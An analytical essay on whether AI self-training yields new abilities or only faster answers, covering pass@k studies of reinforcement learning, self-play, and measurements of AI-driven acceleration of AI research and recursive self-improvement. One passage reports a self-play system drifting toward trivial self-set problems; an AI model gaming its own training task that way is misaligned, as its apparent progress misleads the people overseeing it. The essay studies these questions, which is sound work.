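David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) distinguishes two possible runaway processes. In a speed explosion, fast machines design faster machines, as they do in the model when r is below 2. In an intelligence explosion, intelligent machines design more intelligent ones. Chalmers holds that either could in principle happen without the other, but that they would work particularly well together.

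Yampolskiy explains that Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Chalmers also considers that the qualities we care about may not correlate with the ability to design better software. The argument for a speed explosion avoids this difficulty because, if design consists entirely of computation, a designer running twice as fast finishes the same design in half the time. However, experiments on the outside world would not speed up with the designer.

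Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. If an agent and everything it interacts with speed up equally, their interactions do not change. In Yudkowsky's chip scenario, the researchers would notice only that the planets seemed to move more slowly. If the agent alone speeds up, it has more time to think between events and may make better decisions. Speed is therefore an advantage only relative to something that has not sped up, such as a rival or a deadline.

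Yudkowsky also considers faster minds a less interesting case than better-designed ones. He points out that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a human can do in one. If a chimpanzee would never reach an answer however long it lived, speeding it up would not help.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks speed can replace every other ability, but it doesn't show that speed is unimportant. Twenty doublings make a program about a million times as fast. The 700,000-year search for a solution to Rubik's Cube would then take about eight months. A researcher sped up that much could do a century of thinking in under an hour. In practice, a slow reasoner will never reach many of the answers it could reach in principle, because it will die first or the answers will come too late to use.

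Whether speed alone could be enough depends on what the program would do with unlimited time. A program that searched through all possible programs in order of length, and could recognise a better mind when it found one, would eventually find every such mind. It would then lack only speed, but it would need an enormous amount. Twenty doublings of its speed would let it search programs only 20 bits longer in the same time, and the design of a better mind might take thousands of bits. It would do better to look first for a more efficient way to search.

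## Do language models trained on their own answers learn more or only answer faster?

Many language models now improve by training on answers they wrote themselves. In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of answers to a problem in mathematics or programming. A checker scores each answer 1 if the result matches an answer key or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The model learns only from its own attempts and their scores, not from worked solutions.

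After this training, models get many more problems right at the first attempt. They may have learned to solve problems they could not solve before, or they may just be quicker to find solutions they would eventually have found anyway. Researchers try to tell the difference with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

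pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of about 92%. Suppose training raises its chance per sample from 1% to 50%. This is a large improvement for someone who samples once, but the original model already had a 50% chance of solving the problem within 69 samples, so training may only have made it 69 times faster.

Using a large k is a rough way to apply Dietterich's computational-closure test, which is based on what a system would do with unlimited time. If the original model matches the trained model as k grows, training has probably produced symbol-level learning. If it still fails on problems that the trained model solves, even after hundreds or thousands of samples, training may have added something new.

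### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this test to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images. The largest k was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the problems.

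The trained models were ahead with one sample, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that the researchers kept out of training show the change step by step:

| Training steps | Correct with one sample | Solved within 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
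| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its base model missed.

The right-hand column falls, which would not happen if training only made the model answer faster. Something similar happens when a calculus program prunes its search with a rule learned from its successes. As training makes one kind of solution more likely, other kinds become rarer, including some that a different problem needs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a training method that protects the model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally, and reports that most of the method's advantage comes from keeping that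 ability.

### What pass@k can't tell us

A model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) gives the same warning about any task with few possible answers. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of six AIME problems, excluding a seventh that they could not decide. The base models also caught up on programming problems, which are much harder to solve by guessing because the code has to pass every test.

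Testing with a finite number of samples, k, can also make a speedup look like a new ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 samples on average, it has about a 1% chance of solving it within 1,024. Training that raises its success rate to 50% would then seem to have created the ability.

Increasing k without limit causes the opposite problem, because the test could then never detect learning. A language model gives almost every string of text some probability, so with enough samples it would write a correct solution to any problem that has one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking words at random would work with an astronomically large k. Similarly, Soar could assemble "gaf" from letters before it saw the word, but this did not mean it knew that "gaf" was on the list.

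In practice, the sampling settings exclude some strings. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens at each step, up to a total probability of 95%. With this setting, a solution that needs a token outside that set cannot be generated, however large k is.

The most important weakness is probably that pass@k counts correct answers that the model can't recognise. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If it samples a million answers and picks the most common, it will still be wrong. If training makes the right answer the most common one, it changes the model's choice in a way that more sampling could not. By Dietterich's test, the model on its own has then learned at the knowledge level. Pass@k doesn't show this change because someone with the answer key picks out the correct sample, so it measures the model and the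 checker together.

### Longer training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), an early reply to Yue and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *Ring-Zero* (2026) partly supports this. During training of a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while accuracy with one sample kept rising. The paper concludes that training first unlocks dormant abilities and then makes them reliable. But the early rise could also come from solutions that the base model already produced, though less than once in a thousand tries.

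Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty trained models, including ProRL's second version, with the models they started from. The starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning and often hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Yang measured separately how much of the gain came from finishing within the limit, from being right more often after finishing, and from solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight tries.

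With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. When Yang gave the starting models 64,000 tokens, they scored 80%. This comparison is closer to Dietterich's test than pass@k is, because it gives the starting models more time for each answer instead of more guesses.

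Newly solved problems contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets, after subtracting those that only the starting model solved. Yang also checked 121 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. The starting model solved 87 of them when it got 56 more tries, and another 22 cases disappeared when Yang generated the answers again. Nine were due to the form of the answer, and only three involved real physics.

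Yang's method may understate what training adds. The main physics set included only problems that one of the untrained models could sometimes solve, although a harder set without this filter gave a similar result. Yang also left out problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens. If the omitted problems that it never solved are counted as ones it could not solve, the figure for ProRL's second version rises to 6.7 points. Still, the evidence so far suggests that longer training mostly makes models faster and more reliable.

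### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued instead that reinforcement learning teaches models new skills by combining old ones. For example, a model that can compute f(x) and g(x) separately might learn to compute f(g(x)).

Several later experiments found gains of this kind. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems got 69% of three-part problems right, compared with 40% for a model trained without the pairs. These are averages over single answers, so the other model might have caught up if given more attempts at each problem. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, their models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those they had trained on and combine the numbers in patterns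 they had not seen.

The starting model seems to matter a lot. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from chains of two problems to longer chains, but only if earlier training had included some chains. Without those chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

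The most informative experiment is by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, because they controlled everything their model saw. They invented a grammar whose rules replace single letters with strings, and trained a small model from scratch on random sequences of these replacements, forwards and backwards. The model then had to shrink a long string to a single letter, writing out each step, within 256 tokens. At the harder levels, the ordinary solution was too long to fit within this limit.

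The test had 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none in 1,024 samples, but the trained model could solve problems within 16 samples. It had learned to skip steps. For example, one rule shortens "ae" to "c", and another shortens "bc" to "a". Applying them one at a time turns "bae" into "bc" and then "a", but the trained model could go directly from "bae" to "a".

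These shortcuts are the same kind of thing as Korf's macros and Soar's chunks. Abdulsalam and colleagues seem right that training built solutions the base model could not in practice produce, rather than only making existing solutions more frequent. But every valid shortcut follows from the rules of the grammar, and the model needed shortcuts only because of the token limit. This is therefore symbol-level learning, even though it passes a test that many researchers treat as evidence of new abilities. Learning to combine f and g is also symbol-level, because f(g(x)) already follows deductively from what the model knows.

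More tokens might not have been enough for the base model in practice. At the easiest level, where the ordinary solution fit within the token limit, the model solved only 62.5% of the problems in 1,024 samples.

The checker looked only at the format and the final letter, so the model could also have learned invalid shortcuts that happened to reach the correct letter. A simpler method, which trains the model to copy all of its successful answers, produced many such shortcuts. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer, probably because it also makes the model less likely to repeat steps that are common in failed answers.

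Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. At four levels where the ordinary solution was too long, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits per level within 16 samples. It also learned to simplify "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which no example showed and no training problem required. The simplification follows from the meanings of "or" and "xor", since "Y xor Y" is always false.

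### Help from a teacher

Reinforcement learning works poorly on the hardest problems because a model that never succeeds gets no useful feedback. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every answer in a group fails, each answer's score equals the group's average, so training doesn't favor any answer over another. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, all the answers in a group of eight fail 92% of the time.

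To address this, in each of three rounds they found problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 samples, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them. They then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

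Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's reasoning raised performance at every k they tested. We should expect this if the gain comes from outside information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit on average, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time, but a worked solution can contain a whole method that the model would almost never try.

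### Models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model without human-written problems or answer keys. The model sets programming problems and solves them, and a code executor runs the programs to check its answers. There are three kinds of problem. For a program that doubles a number, the model might have to work out that the input 3 produces 6 (deduction), find an input that produces 6 (abduction), or reconstruct the program from input-output pairs such as 3 and 6, and 5 and 10 (induction).

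The model can make its own task too easy. Liu, Qi and colleagues (*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, 2026) report that Absolute Zero tends to drift towards trivial programs that return their input unchanged. They argue that self-play lasts only if each round produces more learnable structure than the one before. They measured this with epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data.

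They ran Absolute Zero's procedure for nine rounds on a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On abduction problems, the solver's average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. The epiplexity of the problems rose from 48,800 bits to 183,300, then fell to 49,200 in the last round. The solver's scores therefore kept improving even though the amount to learn from the problems did not steadily increase.

These swings may come partly from how epiplexity is measured. On induction problems, every value was close to either 76,000 or 460,000 bits. Liu and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training another model on the problems for several passes and using the pass that gives the shortest total description. The estimate could jump when a different pass is chosen, even if the problems have hardly changed.

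In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the models that set the problems and the models that learned from them. Problems set by stronger models contained more learnable structure, and induction problems contained much more than the other two kinds. Larger learners extracted more structure at first and then less, which they attribute to memorisation.

They recommend improving the problem-setter and checker along with the solver, increasing the model's size and computing time, and having the system look for new information outside itself. Their experiments give some reason to think that simple self-play stalls, but they did not test whether these changes would fix it.

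In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a text generator for increasing epiplexity, without any outside checker. A model trained on the resulting text did better on a set of language tests than one trained on text from a generator that had not been trained this way.

### What comes from outside

We can now classify these systems by what crosses the system boundary after the starting model is complete:

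| System | What comes from outside | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues' mathematics models | Problems, and verdicts from an answer key | Knowledge-level for the model alone, mostly symbol-level for the model and key together |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar model | Problems, and verdicts on the final letter | Symbol-level where the shortcuts are valid |
| Cai and colleagues' models | Problems, verdicts and a teacher's solutions | Knowledge-level if the solutions contain methods the model could not work out |
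| Absolute Zero | Results from a code executor | Knowledge-level for the model alone, symbol-level for the model and executor together |
| Su and colleagues' generator | At most, random choices | Symbol-level if those choices come from a formula |

When a model, considered on its own, learns at the knowledge level from verdicts, the learning is non-determined because a verdict on one problem does not imply how to answer the next. In Absolute Zero, the rules of Python determine what a program prints, just as the rules of chess determine which moves win in AlphaZero. The model therefore gains knowledge from the executor, but the model and executor together only get faster.

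"Without human data" is also a slightly misleading description of Absolute Zero, because its starting model learned from human text. That text is the system's only source of information about anything it can't determine by running programs. The model could keep getting better at predicting what programs print, but it would never learn who won an election held after its training text ended.

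## How far does faster code speed up AI research?

AI companies now use language models to rewrite the programs that train their next language models. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether training method A produces a better model than method B, and each training run takes ten days. A coding agent might rewrite the training program so that the same run takes five days, which would let the laboratory run more tests in the time saved. Or the agent might study the existing results and notice that method A scored higher only because of a few easy problems.

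Running the same computation faster is a symbol-level gain, because the faster program produces the same model.

More experiments can bring in new knowledge, because each result is input to whoever reads it. A test of how users react to a model or how a new chip performs brings in information from outside the laboratory. A training run on data the laboratory already has is more like AlphaZero's games against itself. The researchers learn something from the result, but they and their computers, taken as one system, already had the information needed to produce it, so they only reach the answer sooner.

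By the data-processing inequality, drawing better conclusions from the same data can't add information about the world. A laboratory makes a symbol-level gain when it draws a conclusion that follows from the data and what it already knew. Concluding that method A will also perform better on models a hundred times larger is an inductive leap, which may be wrong.

Knowledge doesn't grow in proportion to speed. When researchers repeat a noisy measurement n times, the random error in the average shrinks only by a factor of √n. Doubling the number of runs reduces the error by 29%, and 52 times as many runs reduce it by a factor of about seven.

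### A kernel that runs 23% faster

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that sped up the training of the language models it runs on. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the most promising versions feed into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This made one kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

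These two figures show roughly how much of the training time the kernel took up. Code that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. If this saved 1% of the total training time, the kernel accounted for about 5% of it, so even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%. Google DeepMind had picked a significant piece of code. Alexander Novikov, a researcher there, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup has the most impact.

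Google DeepMind also reports a speedup of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, and a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. All these figures are the company's own. The scheduling rule doesn't make individual programs faster, but it frees capacity to run more of them. The agent also cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which may matter more to researchers than the 1%.

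One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Larger matrices can be treated as 4 × 4 grids of blocks, so the reduction of about 2% repeats at every level, and the number of multiplications grows more slowly with matrix size. Halving the number that Strassen's method uses would take 34 levels and a matrix with about 3 × 10²⁰ rows.

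### From 3 times faster to 52

Anthropic tests each of its new Claude models on the same task. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

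Anthropic measured this 52-fold speedup itself and warns in a footnote against reading it as a real-world training speedup, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved. The comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure. Google's engineers had presumably already tuned the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved, which would help explain why the gain there was only 23%.

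In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed the experiments themselves, although people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents had learned something about the models they tested, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

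Anthropic's figures for its whole workforce are harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

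Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports another of the company's own measures. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt, with human oversight. The share of AI R&D work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This share does not measure how quickly the research advances.

### Amdahl's law

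Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days: 50 for writing and running code that an agent can speed up, and 50 for everything else, such as choosing the question and interpreting the results. If the code part becomes 52 times faster, it takes just under one day. The full cycle then takes about 51 days, which is only 1.96 times faster.

This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

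overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

| Share of the cycle that gets faster | 3 times faster | 52 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 4.64 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.73 | 14.65 | 20 |

If code takes up half of a 100-day research cycle, increasing its speedup from 3-fold to 52-fold shortens the cycle from 67 days to 51. A further thousand-fold speedup would save less than one more day, while shortening the rest of the work from 50 days to 40 would save ten.

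As Claude writes more code at Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, and staff have more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that people keep doing the same work. If researchers write code for one experiment while another is running, faster coding may not shorten the cycle. But faster coding also makes it worth doing work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. A calculation based on how people used to divide their time leaves out this kind of gain.

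### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle the rest of the cycle by giving them the research questions from two unpublished papers. Human researchers had already submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to control a language model's persona, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

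An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to deal with logistical problems and the extension, and to ask for clearer writing. Eleven collaborators had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

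Both papers still got clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. In the tabular study, the agent tested six statistics computed from the model's internal workings. None helped, so the agent concluded that those workings contained no useful signal. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". More computing power might have let the agent test the same six statistics faster, but it would not have justified the conclusion.

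The agents had time and money to spare. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. In the persona study, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which did not recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments.

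The experiments produced some new knowledge. The persona agent found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which the reviewer considered potentially interesting.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own approach to the same question and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding system and found nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the failures were specific to one model or set of tools, though we can't tell from it how later models would do.

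Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

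### Two years of progress in one

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. In September, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 and estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

An outside study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached a higher estimate. For the study, published on 5 November 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration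 to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

This is better evidence than the company's own polls, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic supplied the data and redacted parts of the report. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and added that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

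The figure of 1.9 is close to the 1.96 in the Amdahl's law example only by coincidence. Nobody has shown that half of Anthropic's research cycle became 52 times faster.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speedup on 52% of the work would give an overall speedup of 1.9. But the gap between 12 and 1.9 could have other explanations. The staff may overestimate their productivity, further progress may have become harder, and the 12-fold figure is for a recent model while the 1.9 covers a whole year.

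### Fifteen per cent per point

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the pace won't necessarily keep rising. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms.

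They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have also roughly tripled, so they set this number at 1.
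- **The gain in research effort from each extra point on the index.** This is the number they know least about, so call it x.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.

The condition is therefore 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must be more than about 0.15. Growth would speed up by itself, as in the doubling model when r is below 2, if each extra point raised research productivity by more than about 15%.

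To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues used the 4-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when AI gave little or no clear benefit. A 4-fold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. The researchers think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

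The staff who reported a 12-fold gain in the METR study had reported about half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At the threshold, productivity doubles every 4.5 points, so the condition was met over that period if the newer model was less than 4.5 points better and the staff's estimates accurately measured research effort. Both are large assumptions. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

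An acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes, one after the other, and AI speeds up only one of them. By Amdahl's law, the other process eventually takes up almost all of the training time. Improvements to a kernel can also run out. If a kernel already uses half of what the chip can do, it can become at most twice as fast.

Training methods have much more room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700. To make gains like that, researchers have to change what the program computes, then test whether the resulting model is better. These tests take a lot of computing. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A faster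 kernel reduces the computing time each experiment needs, but an agent that only writes code faster may still have to wait for the results.
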